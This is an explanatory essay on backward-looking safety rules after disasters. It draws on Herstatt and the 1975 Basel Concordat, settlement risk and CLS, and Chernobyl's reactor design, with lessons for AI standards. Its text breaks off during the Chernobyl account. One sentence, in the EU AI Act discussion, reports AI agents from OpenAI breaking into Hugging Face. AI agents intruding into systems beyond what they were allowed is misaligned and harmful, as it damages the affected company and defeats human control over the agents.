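# Safety rules written after disasters: why they look backward, and what this means for AI standards

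## What it means for a safety rule to look backward

Many of the rules that govern dangerous industries date from the months after a disaster. After a bank collapses or a reactor burns, investigators look for the causes and governments write rules to prevent a repeat. Critics argue that such rules guard only against failures that have already happened. The same concern now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), for which governments are drafting standards soon after the first serious incidents.

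Two international cases are the standard examples. The *History of the Basel Committee*, by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes how central bank governors set up what became the Basel Committee after the West German bank Bankhaus Herstatt failed in 1974, and how the committee issued the "Concordat", a paper on how national authorities should share the supervision of banks' foreign offices, in 1975. After the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986, governments adopted two conventions. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* obliges states to report accidents whose radiation may cross a border, and the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency* sets out how states help one another.

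Malcolm Sparrow, who teaches public management at Harvard, responded to the complaint that regulators had learned nothing from the savings and loan crisis, in which hundreds of American savings institutions failed in the 1980s and early 1990s. In *Lessons from the Financial 'Accident'*, Sparrow (2009) replied that they had learned how to prevent another savings and loan crisis. He worried about how different the next disaster would need to be before those lessons looked too narrow. In industries with mature regulation, he argued, every catastrophic failure is new, because regulators have already dealt with the major causes of the old ones.

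If rules written after disasters work, the disasters that still happen will be ones the rules did not cover, and they will look different from the earlier ones. We would therefore expect a run of unfamiliar disasters whether the rules were successful or too narrow. To show that a rule was too narrow, a critic must also show that its makers could have written a wider one with what they knew at the time.

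### Crisis-born regimes and backward-looking rules

A crisis-born regime is a set of safety rules or institutions that governments or regulators created in direct response to a disaster. Many disasters lead to no such regime, and much regulation is not a response to a disaster. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), a study of regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, names Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as events that perhaps led to no significant change in the rules, and the American Acid Rain Program of 1990 as a large change that no crisis preceded. *Policy Shock*, the book that contains this chapter, describes responses ranging from cosmetic measures that mask inaction to reorganised government institutions and tighter standards.

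A safety rule looks backward when its makers base its scope on the features of a past failure instead of a survey of possible failures. Crisis-born rules, which are written in response to a disaster, often look backward, but they don't have to. After a fire in one road tunnel, for example, a government could list every way people might die in a tunnel and write rules for the whole list.

A rule can also be too narrow when no disaster prompted it. The definition of a "serious incident" in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, was written for AI systems, meaning finished products. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that legislators did not adapt the definition when they added duties for AI models, the trained programs inside such products. As a result, the definition is a poor fit for the July 2026 incident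 in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The drafters based the definition's scope on the technology that existed when they wrote it. Any gaps found in rules written after disasters therefore have to be compared with the gaps in rules written in calmer times.

Any such comparison needs a way to tell when two accidents are the same. From here on, a kind of failure means a class of accidents that the same safeguards would prevent. Without a definition like this, a critic can always call the next disaster new and a defender can always call it a repetition. Engineering X's *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies* compares the investigations of twelve disasters, including an explosion at a British fuel depot, the crash of a military aircraft and a fuel accident at a Hungarian nuclear plant. The engineering failures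 were very different, but the organisational and cultural weaknesses that preceded them were strikingly similar. Classifying these disasters by the part that broke would therefore give many kinds of failure, while classifying them by how the organisations were run might give only a few.

We can apply the definition to each case by naming a safeguard and asking whether it would have stopped both accidents. This also helps rule out descriptions too broad to be useful in a rule. "A better safety culture" might have prevented all twelve disasters, but a regulator cannot easily write that into a rule or check that a firm has it. Because all twelve cases ended in disaster, we cannot learn from the comparison how many firms with the same weaknesses never have one.

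### Cause, channel and response

An accident has several parts, and a rule may deal with only one of them. In an invented example, a dye works keeps solvent in a tank beside a river. One night a corroded valve on the tank gives way. The solvent runs into a floor drain that empties into the river, and the current carries the solvent to the waterworks of a town ten kilometres downstream. The night manager telephones head office, but nobody telephones the town, and the waterworks pumps contaminated water for six hours.

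The corroded valve is the technical cause, the defect or act without which the accident would not have happened. The drain and the river are the channel of harm, the route by which damage spread beyond the place of failure. The missing telephone call is the response failure, which is anything that went wrong after the accident began, such as late warnings or authorities failing to coordinate.

Each part suggests a rule, and the three rules would cover very different ranges of accidents. An order to inspect tank valves would prevent this accident and others like it, but not a burst hose. An order to build a basin around the tank would catch the solvent whether it came from the valve, the hose or an overfilled tank. A duty to telephone the waterworks would help the town after any spill the manager noticed, including spills nobody had imagined when the rule was written, but it would not prevent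 any of them or protect the fish. In this example, rules further from the technical cause cover more accidents but do less about each. A rule about warning can therefore apply widely but have a weak effect, which matters for both of the standard cases.

Public discussion tends to focus on the valve. *Disasters as systems failures* (Toft and Reynolds, 2005) lists the belief that disasters are solely technical among the popular myths about them. People who believe this will expect an engineering solution to be enough to prevent a recurrence. At the dye works, a new valve would not close the drain or put the town's telephone number on the manager's desk.

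### Three faults under one phrase

People usually call this criticism "fighting the last war". The economist Robert Shiller explained the phrase in a 2016 column for Project Syndicate. Generals know that weapons and battlefields change, he wrote, but they are sometimes slow to plan for the new ones, and they wrongly assume that their soldiers' mood and beliefs will be the same as last time. Shiller thought that financial regulators make similar mistakes. His reading is sensible, but people use the phrase for at least three separate faults, and a rule can have any one of them without the others.

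One fault is that the rule leaves out the cause of the last failure. If the government's only response to the spill is the duty to telephone the waterworks, valves will go on corroding at every dye works in the country. Writers on financial law offer several explanations for this fault. Romano (2013), in *Regulating in the Dark*, observes that legislators typically pass major financial laws during a crisis or soon after it, before anyone has an informed understanding of the causes. In a later postscript, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she adds that legislators who feel they must act quickly turn to ready-made solutions. *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* reports another explanation from the academic literature, that crisis-driven rules often serve more to calm public outrage than to solve the underlying problem. These explanations concern finance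 and may not apply to nuclear plants or aircraft, where investigators can often examine the wreckage. A rule that deals only with telephone calls is also reasonable if the national inspectorate is already replacing the valves.

A second fault is that the rule fits the last failure so closely that it misses others. The government orders a yearly inspection of that make of valve on solvent tanks, and the next spill comes from a hose. Sparrow worries about this. Romano notes a related problem, that requirements which suit one set of conditions can become inappropriate as the economy and technology change. It is debatable how much of this regulators can avoid. Shiller concluded that the most urgent financial regulations will always be specific to their time and context, which would mean that regulators cannot act without accepting some narrowness.

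The third fault is that the rule creates a new danger. The government orders dye works to seal their floor drains. At the next leak the solvent stays indoors, its vapour collects under the roof, and a spark sets it alight. Romano warns that even laws written in the best of circumstances can have such perverse consequences, so haste after a disaster is at most part of the explanation. A rule based on a wide survey of hazards could also have required sealed drains.

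These three faults call for different evidence and different remedies. To find out whether a rule leaves out the cause, one compares it with the investigation of the accident that prompted it. To find out whether it is too narrow, one needs later accidents, or at least a credible list of possible ones. To show that it creates danger, one needs an accident in which the safeguard itself played a part. More time for investigation might cure an omission, and wider drafting might cure narrowness, but neither would have revealed the problem with the vapour. Finding that kind of problem requires testing the measure before it becomes compulsory.

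At first sight, the Concordat and the Chernobyl conventions look like rules that left out the cause of the last failure, though people usually cite them as rules that fit it too closely. The stated objective of the Concordat, formally the Basel Committee's *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), was to guide cooperation between national authorities. But the Herstatt collapse had exposed settlement risk in currency trading, the risk of paying one side of a trade and never receiving the other, and Schenk (2024) finds in *Moving Money* that banks took almost 30 years to develop an institutional response to it. The notification convention sets out when states must report an accident and has no requirements for reactor design. A closer look at what went wrong in 1974 and 1986 may change this first impression, but if a rule never dealt with the cause of the last failure,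 its flaw cannot simply be that it copied that failure too faithfully.

### Prescriptive and goal-setting rules

A rule's wording also affects what it will miss. A prescriptive rule names the measure the operator must take. For the dye works, it might require a steel valve of a certain thickness and an inspection every March.

A goal-setting rule sets the result an operator must achieve and lets the operator choose the measures. For the dye works, it might require the owner to keep all solvent out of the river by any means the owner can show to be effective.

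British workplace safety law mainly sets goals. The Health and Safety Executive's *Innovation in regulation* (2017) justifies this on the grounds that those who create risks are best placed to control them and need flexibility to do so as technology changes. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018) found that regulators rarely use a purely goals-based or purely rules-based approach. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) avoids the usual labels as too inconsistent.

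A goal can be as backward-looking as a prescriptive rule if its author has only one accident in mind. The goal of keeping solvent out of the river does not cover vapour, while an order to inspect every valve, hose and pipe on every tank is prescriptive but fairly broad. There is some reason to associate prescriptive rules with looking backward. Decker finds that regulators favour them where hazards are manifest, risks are high and the public is very concerned, as is the case just after a disaster. He also cites the presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which concluded that the regulatory system had produced "rule-following automatons" and that staff training neglected the principles of reactor safety. But he found little systematic evidence on how the two approaches perform, and he records complaints about goal-setting too, including weak accountability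 and small firms that do too much or too little.

### From accident to rule

Each of these faults enters at some point between the accident and the finished rule. Buchanan and Denyer, in *Researching Tomorrow's Crisis*, arrange research on disasters along a sequence of six phases: an incubation period, the incident, crisis management, investigation, organisational learning, and the implementation of lessons. That sequence suits a single organisation. Safety rules need one that starts at the investigation, makes room for bargaining between governments, and continues past the day on which the rule takes effect:

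1. Diagnosis. Investigators work out what happened, often while politicians are already promising action. A wrong or incomplete diagnosis can leave the cause out of everything that follows.
2. Choice of problem. Officials decide which part of the accident the rule will deal with: the valve, the drain or the telephone call.
3. Agreement. Governments, regulators and industry settle on what they can all accept, which may be a good deal less than the diagnosis supports.
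4. Drafting. Lawyers and technical experts fix the scope and the wording, and with them the accidents that the rule will cover.
5. The next failure. A later accident falls inside the rule's scope or outside it, or the safeguard turns out to be part of the trouble.
6. Revision. The rule-makers amend the rule, replace it or leave it alone. A narrow first rule does much less harm where revision is quick, and The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) makes a related point about AI: the choice between acting now with the wrong goals and waiting until it is too late is a false one, because it assumes that governments have only one shot.

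## The Herstatt failure and the 1975 Basel Concordat

Bankhaus Herstatt, in Cologne, was only the 35th largest bank in West Germany. The authorities closed it on 26 June 1974, and within days international dollar payments in New York had almost stopped. The Basel Committee completed the Concordat on 26 September 1975, but this rule would have changed very little about what happened in June 1974.

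### The bank and its losses

The dollar began to float in March 1973, after decades of fixed exchange rates. Schenk (2021), in *The Development of International Correspondent Banking in the USA 1970–89*, points out that hardly any currency trader then under 60 could have had experience of floating rates. Herstatt's traders bet on the direction of the dollar. They built up open positions, buying more of a currency than they sold or the reverse, so the bank gained or lost whenever the rate moved.

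The bank had daily limits on these positions. Its seven traders recorded their deals on a small computer that printed a list once a day. A cancel key let them keep deals off the list, so they could exceed the limits unnoticed. In June 1974 losses of about 470 million Deutschmarks (DM) came to light, more than ten times the bank's capital of DM44 million.

The technical cause was therefore a set of oversized and partly hidden currency positions. Herstatt was under supervision, and Mourlon-Druol (2015), in *Trust is good, control is better*, argues that the German authorities received early and repeated warnings about the bank's dealings but responded in limited and ineffective ways.

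### 26 June 1974, hour by hour

A currency trade needs two payments, usually in two countries. On the morning of 26 June, several banks that had bought dollars from Herstatt paid for them by sending marks through the German payment system. They could not take these payments back. Herstatt was due to deliver the dollars in New York, where it was five hours earlier.

Herstatt's dollar payments went through Chase Manhattan, its main correspondent in New York. A correspondent is a bank that keeps an account for a foreign bank and makes payments from it. Herstatt had asked Chase to pay out about $352 million that day and had told it to expect money from 13 banks to cover the sum.

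German officials had spent several days investigating Herstatt and looking for a rescuer. That afternoon, after the German payment system had closed for the day, the federal banking supervisor withdrew the bank's licence and ordered it into liquidation. The Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems' *Settlement Risk in Foreign Exchange Transactions* (1996), a report by the central banks of the Group of Ten (G10) industrial countries, puts the closure at 3.30 pm in Frankfurt, which was 10.30 am in New York. Schenk puts it half an hour earlier. Both times fall after the day's mark payments were complete but before Herstatt had completed its dollar payments.

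Chase stopped all payments from Herstatt's account and cancelled or recalled every payment Herstatt had ordered for the day. It received only one of the covering payments it was expecting, $64 million from Commerzbank in Düsseldorf. The banks that had paid marks in the morning did not get their dollars.

### One trade in numbers

Schenk found the details of one such purchase in the files of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On 25 June the New York bank Morgan Guaranty agreed to buy $13 million from Herstatt for DM33.1835 million, a rate of about DM2.55 to the dollar.

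If Herstatt had failed that night, before either bank had paid, Morgan would have kept its marks and bought the dollars from someone else. If the dollar had risen by 2% in the meantime, the $13 million would have cost about DM33.85 million. Morgan would have lost the difference of DM0.66 million, or roughly $255,000.

In fact Morgan paid the marks on 26 June and received nothing. It was out of pocket by the full $13 million, about fifty times as much as in the imagined case. The exchange rate hardly affected this loss. Morgan had in effect lent Herstatt $13 million for a few hours without security, and Herstatt failed before repaying it.

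The Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems later defined this exposure as the full amount of the currency bought. It lasts from the time a bank can no longer cancel its own payment without someone else's consent until the bank receives the other currency with finality. Its length therefore depends on cancellation deadlines and how quickly a bank's staff check their accounts, as well as on time zones. The committee surveyed about 80 banks in the mid-1990s and found that a typical exposure lasted one to two business days, and that many banks needed another day or two to establish whether they had been paid. A bank could have three days' worth of trades at risk, and the amount owed by a single counterparty could exceed the bank's capital. The committee considered the common name for settlement risk, "Herstatt risk", inappropriate because the risk had appeared in differing circumstances.

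### How the payments stopped

Herstatt's failure also affected banks other than Morgan and the other direct counterparties. Most international dollar payments went through CHIPS, a computer system opened in 1970 by the New York Clearing House, an association of the city's large banks. Each morning, foreign banks cabled the New York banks, asking them to pay out large sums. The New York banks usually paid before the money to cover these payments arrived, trusting that it would come by the end of the day.

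On Thursday 27 June many banks told their New York correspondents to pay nothing until they had confirmation that the other side of the trade had been paid abroad. Banks relied on incoming payments to cover their own, so each delay caused further delays. Wriston (2007), in *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital*, recalled that the bankers' nightmare came true on Friday afternoon, during a retirement party for Citibank's senior credit officer. Norman, in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*, quotes a New York Fed official who told other central bankers that the clearing ran until one in the morning on two or three consecutive days. By Monday 1 July almost no payments were going through.

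The Clearing House then treated every payment instruction stored in its computer as released, and gave banks until 10 am the next day to recall any of them. This got the system moving again. On the Tuesday banks recalled only two payments, but one was a $16 million payment that Chase had made for a Milan bank, Banca Privata Finanziaria. Most of it was on its way to Swiss Bank Corporation. The three main Swiss banks agreed to stop dealing with their New York correspondents. A New York Fed memo put daily clearings at about $36 billion, down from about $60 billion before the collapse.

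The recall rule moved the uncertainty to European banks. A bank in London or Zurich that received dollars on Monday could not be sure until the end of Tuesday that it could keep them. Norman found in the Bank of England's archive that London clearing banks refused to accept sterling payments that the sender might recall if a matching New York payment failed. On 16 July their chairman telexed the New York Clearing House to ask for an immediate return to unconditional payment, and the Dutch bankers' association sent a similar protest a week later. The telexes describe the arrangement as still in force, which suggests that the extension to 10 am lasted until at least late July, although Schenk writes that it lasted only a few days.

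Other banks also had trouble dealing. Schroders told the Bank of England on 16 July that raising six-month deposits, which had once taken five minutes, now took half a day. Charterhouse Japhet, another London bank, reported that it could get no quotations in Switzerland. In Germany, it said, it could deal normally in Hamburg but not at all in Frankfurt or Düsseldorf. By 18 July the governor had agreed that the Bank should "delicately" let it be known that it would consider helping British banks in difficulty.

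Two failures in handling the crisis made it worse. The German supervisor closed the bank when only one side of the day's trades had settled, and the New York banks then changed their rules without the agreement of the European banks that depended on them. A rule on the timing of closures might have helped with the first failure, but the Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems concluded in 1996 that the payment systems of the major currencies are never all closed at the same time during the working week, and that a supervisor who discovers large losses often cannot wait.

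### The text of the Concordat

The G10 governors asked the new Basel Committee to look for ways of giving early warning when trouble in one country's banks might spread to others. Blunden, a Bank of England official and the committee's first chairman, wrote in *International co-operation in banking supervision* (1977) that members quickly rejected an international reporting system. It would have duplicated national arrangements, broken the law in many countries and been very difficult to coordinate. They decided instead to rely on national supervisors, who would meet regularly and come to trust one another enough to pass on unconfirmed worries.

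The committee also considered who should supervise a bank's offices abroad, and this became the subject of the Concordat. The document remained confidential until March 1981, although Blunden described most of its contents in public in 1977. *International Banking* (1981), a collection of conference papers from the Ente Luigi Einaudi, an Italian institute for banking studies, reprints the full text, which is about three pages long.

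Its basic aim is that no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision. The authors add that supervision should be adequate by the standards of both the home authority (they call it the parent authority) and the host authority. They then divide the work according to the type of office and the aspect of its business:

| | Branch (legally part of the parent bank) | Subsidiary (separate local company with one foreign parent bank) | Joint venture (separate local company with several parents) |
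|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity, the ability to pay debts as they fall due | Host first; home also concerned, because the branch draws on the whole bank's funds | Host first; home may be concerned, for example if the parent has promised stand-by credit | As for a subsidiary |
| Solvency, having assets worth more than debts | Essentially home | Host first; home takes account of losses the parent may feel morally bound to cover | As for a subsidiary |
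| Currency positions, where the bank's own safety is at stake | Divided as in the rows above | Divided as in the rows above | Divided as in the rows above |
| Currency positions, where the balance of payments or orderly markets are at stake | Host | Host | Host |

These guidelines are loose. The committee wrote that it could not draw up clear-cut rules for every situation, and Blunden conceded two years later that the results "barely comprise guidelines". The rest of the document is about information. The committee asked governments to let host authorities send copies of banks' reports to home authorities, even where secrecy laws then prevented this, and to let home authorities inspect their banks' offices abroad or have the host authorities do it for them.

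The Concordat devotes one short paragraph to currency trading, which ruined Herstatt. The paragraph gives three reasons why authorities supervise currency positions and assigns each to the home or host authority. It sets no limit on the size of a position and no standard for how a bank should record its deals. The introduction lists currency operations as one of three aspects of supervision and notes that countries supervise them partly out of concern for liquidity and solvency. According to a later passage, inspections by the home authority would be useful for controlling currency positions. The Concordat does not mention the settlement of currency trades.

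### What it would have changed in 1974

The Concordat addressed neither the technical cause of Herstatt's failure nor the way it harmed other banks. If the Concordat had been in force in June 1974, the German supervisor would have been responsible for Herstatt's solvency, as it already was, and the traders could still have hidden their deals. Morgan would still have paid its marks in the morning and waited for dollars from Chase, because the Concordat covered branches, subsidiaries and joint ventures, but not accounts with correspondent banks.

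An early-warning system might not have done much better, since the German authorities already had warnings. It could have helped only if those warnings had reached supervisors abroad and they had persuaded their own banks to stop trading with Herstatt.

The Concordat fits some of that summer's other failures better than it fits Herstatt's. The Israel-British Bank of Tel Aviv collapsed in July 1974 together with its London subsidiary, and the British and Israeli authorities had not agreed which of them was responsible for the London bank. Under the Concordat, the host authority has primary responsibility for a subsidiary's solvency, while the home authority watches what the parent may have to pay. The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past* lists losses at branches and subsidiaries of Lloyds, UBS and NatWest in the same period. Schenk connects the trading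 losses at Lloyds and NatWest with the cost and strain of opening offices abroad. A home authority's right to inspect its banks' currency positions in another country was directly useful for offices like these.

The Concordat only partly fits the failure of Franklin National Bank of New York in October 1974. Franklin had a branch in London, so the British and American authorities had supervisory duties to divide. But its head, Michele Sindona, was an owner of both Franklin and the Milan bank whose payment Chase had recalled in July. Neither bank was an office of the other, so the Concordat's categories did not cover the link between them.

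The committee's members therefore seem to have been responding to the whole summer's events and to a decade of banks expanding abroad. Their rule addressed a weakness that several failures had exposed, though Herstatt was a poor example of it. A rule modelled closely on Herstatt would have dealt with currency limits and payment times instead.

Two other responses dealt with parts of the Herstatt case that the Concordat left out, though neither dealt with the settlement of currency trades. *Moving Money*, by Schenk, records that after the summer of 1974 central banks introduced national measures aimed at the technical cause, to improve banks' internal control of currency trading. The committee's meetings also helped authorities coordinate. Blunden reported that when a small group of banks centred on the Banque pour l'Amérique du Sud collapsed in 1976, supervisors in four countries handled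 it smoothly because they knew one another from Basel. However, he was describing his own committee's work, and the banks were small.

### Ambrosiano, BCCI and the revisions

Supervision of banks' foreign operations, the subject of the Concordat, caused trouble again in 1982, when Banco Ambrosiano of Milan collapsed. It had borrowed heavily abroad through a Luxembourg holding company that the authorities there did not regard as a bank. The Italian authorities protected depositors in Milan, but neither country would cover the holding company's debts.

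The 1975 Concordat had warned of this kind of gap, in which one authority might classify a foreign office as a bank while the other did not, but it offered no way to close it.

In May 1983 the Basel Committee replaced the 1975 text with *Principles for the supervision of banks' foreign establishments (Concordat)*. The new text's introduction does not name Ambrosiano. It attributes the change mainly to consolidated supervision, which the governors had since accepted and under which an authority judges a bank by its worldwide business as a whole. A European Community proposal in the volume from Ente Luigi Einaudi records that the G10 governors had urged this approach on national authorities in June 1979, before the Ambrosiano collapse. The proposal lists Italy and Luxembourg among the member states that still had no provision for it.

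Supervisors therefore had the right idea about consolidation three years before Ambrosiano collapsed, but the two countries concerned had not yet put it into law. The revised text also expressly excludes the question of which central bank should lend to a failing bank's foreign offices, which was close to what the Luxembourg creditors wanted to know.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which supervisors closed in July 1991, was even harder to assign to a supervisor. It was registered in Luxembourg but run largely from London, so its formal home supervisor saw only a small part of its business. A year later the Basel Committee issued *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992), citing only "recent developments". The committee's members still considered the Concordat's principles sound but recognised that supervisors needed to make a greater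 effort to apply them, so they turned some of the principles into minimum standards that G10 authorities would expect each other to meet.

The Ambrosiano and BCCI cases show that the 1975 Concordat was too weak to make governments act on it, even though it covered roughly the right kind of failure. Critics usually have a different weakness in mind.

### Who was responsible for settlement?

Regulators had no comparable rule on settlement risk to revise. Schenk read the minutes of the Basel Committee's early meetings and found that members paid little attention to the payment problems Herstatt had caused. She suggests this may have been because banks were already suing to recover their losses, and adds that payments through CHIPS soon began to flow more smoothly.

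A working party on SWIFT, a network that commercial banks were building to send each other payment instructions, also considered international payments. The G10 governors had approved it early in 1974, before the collapse. Schenk found that the working party worried mainly that SWIFT might later settle payments as well. By 1977 it had concluded that this was unlikely for some years and that central banks needed only to monitor progress. Settlement stayed with the commercial banks, which the central banks trusted to protect themselves. According to the Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems, the G10 central banks began to study payment systems only in the early 1980s.

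Settlement was therefore assigned to no one in particular, but bankers and officials kept a strong memory of Herstatt throughout, as Schenk (2026) stresses in *Forgotten and remembered nightmares Herstatt Risk in the global payments system*. She attributes the delay to technical, operational and legal obstacles that private banks could not overcome on their own, and to central banks' difficulty coordinating with each other.

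The makers of the Concordat could hardly have ordered banks to use a settlement system that did not exist, but they could have asked banks to measure and limit their settlement exposures. A New York Fed official had already explained, in a memo of 5 July 1974, that banks extended credit whenever they paid before receiving cover. The central banks did not produce a strategy until 1996, and in its first part they asked each bank to measure its settlement exposures and control them like any other credit. A simple version of this in 1975 would not have removed the risk, but a bank with a limit on what it would pay to Herstatt before being paid would have had less to lose.

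### From the New York clearing to CLS

The first repair, same-day settlement of dollar payments, was already under discussion when Herstatt failed. Dollars paid through the New York Clearing House became freely usable only on the next business day. The New York Fed had proposed immediate settlement in 1967, but the banks opposed it, partly because the delay gave them time to trace missing payments and made their balance sheets look bigger. They accepted the principle in 1969 but struggled with computer capacity and closing times. Same-day settlement began on 1 October 1981.

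This shortened the period of uncertainty for dollar payments in general, but it would not have prevented Morgan's loss. Chase had cancelled Herstatt's dollar payments on the day they were due, hours after Morgan had paid the marks. As long as the two halves of a trade settled separately, a bank could fail between the two payments.

Banks suffered the same kind of loss seventeen years after Herstatt, when BCCI was closed on 5 July 1991. According to the Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems, an institution in London paid sterling to BCCI that day and did not receive the dollars it was due in return. BCCI had sent the order for the dollars to its New York correspondent the day before. The payment should have gone out at 7 am, but a limit on how much one CHIPS member would accept from another held it in a queue until shortly before 4 pm, and the correspondent then cancelled it. A Japanese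 bank lost the yen it had paid in Tokyo in much the same way.

Without the limit, the London institution would almost certainly have received its dollars. American banks used such limits to reduce risk within CHIPS, but here the limit helped to cause a loss outside it. This is the third fault from the previous section, a measure that creates a new danger, and it arose in a system that its members had improved over many years.

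Payment versus payment does deal with the gap, because one currency changes hands finally only if the other does too. The Bank of England improvised something close to it in February 1990, when the American securities group Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed. Drexel's London trading company was solvent, but neither it nor its counterparties dared to pay first. The Bank invited the counterparties to pay into accounts in its own name. When a counterparty's money arrived, the Bank told the Drexel company, which then paid its side of the trade. Once the counterparty had been paid and had consented, the Bank released the money it held. The arrangement ran for a week and worked because the company could pay, its parent provided the cash and everyone trusted the Bank.

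A permanent version needed links between payment systems in many countries. Under the 1996 strategy, banks would control their own exposures, groups of banks would build shared settlement services, and central banks would press both to hurry. Two years later the Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems (1998) reported encouraging progress but said more needed to be done. CLS Bank, which large banks had founded in 1997, began operating in 2002.

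If CLS had settled the June 1974 trade, Morgan would have paid its marks to CLS, which would have released them only if Herstatt paid its dollars to CLS. When the dollars failed to arrive, Morgan would have kept its DM33.1835 million and bought dollars elsewhere. It might still have faced a worse exchange rate and a shortage of dollars that afternoon, because payment versus payment removes neither risk.

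### What is still exposed

The newest figures come from a BIS survey of currency dealers in 49 jurisdictions. *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (Conway, Drehmann, Lovell and colleagues, 2026) reports that banks settled about $14.2 trillion in currency obligations on an average day in April 2025. Only 36% went through payment versus payment. Another 54% settled by methods that reduce the risk without removing it, such as netting, in which two banks offset their trades and pay only the difference. The remaining 10%, more than $1.4 trillion a day, was unprotected, as Morgan's marks had been.

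The paper also compares these results with a 2006 survey, leaving out trades within a single banking group. The unprotected share fell from 32% to 15%, mainly because banks made more use of netting. The share settled by payment versus payment rose only from 54% to 56%. Because the market more than doubled, the unprotected amount still rose, from about $1.28 trillion a day to $1.42 trillion. The results cannot be compared with the 2019 and 2022 surveys because the method changed.

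Existing systems cannot settle much of the remaining unprotected amount. CLS settles only 18 currencies, many smaller financial firms have no access to it, and payment versus payment systems generally cannot take trades that must settle the same day. But about a quarter of the unprotected amount, $347 billion a day, came from trades that were eligible for such a system. Based on anecdotal evidence, the article lists missed deadlines and tight payment schedules among the possible reasons these trades were not settled that way.

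It is also uncertain how far the new systems would prevent a repeat of the wider stoppage of July 1974. Conway and colleagues argue that payment versus payment helps, because a bank that knows it cannot lose its money has less reason to withhold payment. But Norman expects healthy banks to delay payments again if governments let a large bank fail. He points to delays in Britain's main large-value payment system in October 2008, just before the government rescued Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS.

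## Chernobyl and the 1986 nuclear conventions

On 26 April 1986, reactor number 4 at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Exactly five months later, governments adopted the notification and assistance conventions. Neither contains a rule on how to build or run a reactor. The Basel Committee had similarly left out the cause of Herstatt's failure. But the conventions were more closely related to the accident that prompted them, because the notification convention addressed the Soviet government's delay in warning its neighbours. Engineers dealt with the reactors' design separately, first within the Soviet Union and later with Western help.

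### How steam raised the reactor's power

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK. The main international account of the design's faults is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which specialists call INSAG-7. The report comes from INSAG, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy.

A reactor makes heat by a chain reaction. Uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms once something has slowed them down. In the RBMK, blocks of graphite slowed the neutrons. Water flowing up past the fuel carried away the heat and absorbed some neutrons. Reactivity is the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or shrink. At zero reactivity the power is steady, and above zero it rises.

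Some of the water boiled as it passed through the core. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water because it is much less dense. When more of the water turned to steam, more neutrons were left to split uranium, the power rose, and the extra heat boiled more water. In most Western reactors the water itself slows the neutrons, so a loss of water weakens the chain reaction.

Engineers call steam bubbles voids and measure the strength of this effect with the void coefficient:

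void coefficient = change in reactivity ÷ change in the percentage of the coolant's volume that is steam

The RBMK's void coefficient was negative with fresh fuel, so steam slowed the reactor down. In normal service, with partly used fuel, the coefficient was between +0.00020 and +0.00025 for each percentage point of steam. Losing all the water would have raised the reactivity by 0.020 to 0.025.

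That was a dangerous amount. Most neutrons appear at the instant an atom splits, but a small fraction, about 0.005 in this case, appear seconds later. While reactivity stays below this fraction, the chain reaction cannot grow without the late neutrons, so power rises slowly enough for people and machines to control it. Above the fraction, power can multiply many times in a second. Losing all the water would have added reactivity equal to four to five times this fraction. On the same figures, and ignoring other effects, turning another 20% to 25% of the coolant to steam would have added reactivity equal to the whole fraction.

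The designers had accepted this for economic reasons. A new RBMK had extra neutron absorbers fixed in some of its fuel channels, and plants removed them over time to get more energy from the fuel. A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA printed as an annex, found that as Chernobyl's reactor number 1 went from 215 absorbers to 39, the measured total effect of steam rose from slightly negative to 4.9 times the delayed neutron fraction. The design documents still described the coefficient as negative.

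Control rods, which absorb neutrons, also limited the effect of steam as long as enough of them were in the core. Operators had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods there, but they believed this was only to balance the power across a core 7 metres high and almost 12 metres wide. The computer that calculated this number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

### How the shutdown rods added power

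In an emergency, operators shut a reactor down by driving all the control rods into the core. In the RBMK, this could briefly increase the reactor's power.

Most control rods entered from above, and each had a length of graphite below its absorbing part. When an operator raised a rod, the graphite replaced the absorber in the channel and kept water out. But the graphite was shorter than the core, so when the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

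When the rods came down again, the graphite pushed the water out of the lowest part of the core. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity at the bottom rose while the absorbing part of each rod was still near the top. The rods took 18 seconds to enter fully. At an even speed, the graphite would have displaced the water in about three seconds.

This mattered little if many rods were already partly inserted. It was dangerous if the operators had raised nearly all of them and power was concentrated near the top and bottom of the core, because the lower half then behaved almost like a separate reactor.

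### The night of the test

Engineers at Chernobyl wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after they had cut off its steam could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They planned to do the test with the reactor producing 700 megawatts of heat. Before the test, the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. When the operators reduced the power further, it fell to 30 megawatts, and they could raise it only to 200. By then they had withdrawn almost all the control rods. They changed the test on the spot and went ahead.

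As the turbine slowed, the four pumps it was driving slowed too, and more of the water turned to steam. An operator pressed the emergency button. Within seconds the power reached perhaps a hundred times its normal level, according to an estimate reported in Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. The enclosure around the core could withstand about two of the reactor's roughly 1,700 fuel channels bursting. More than two burst, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover and tore the remaining channels apart.

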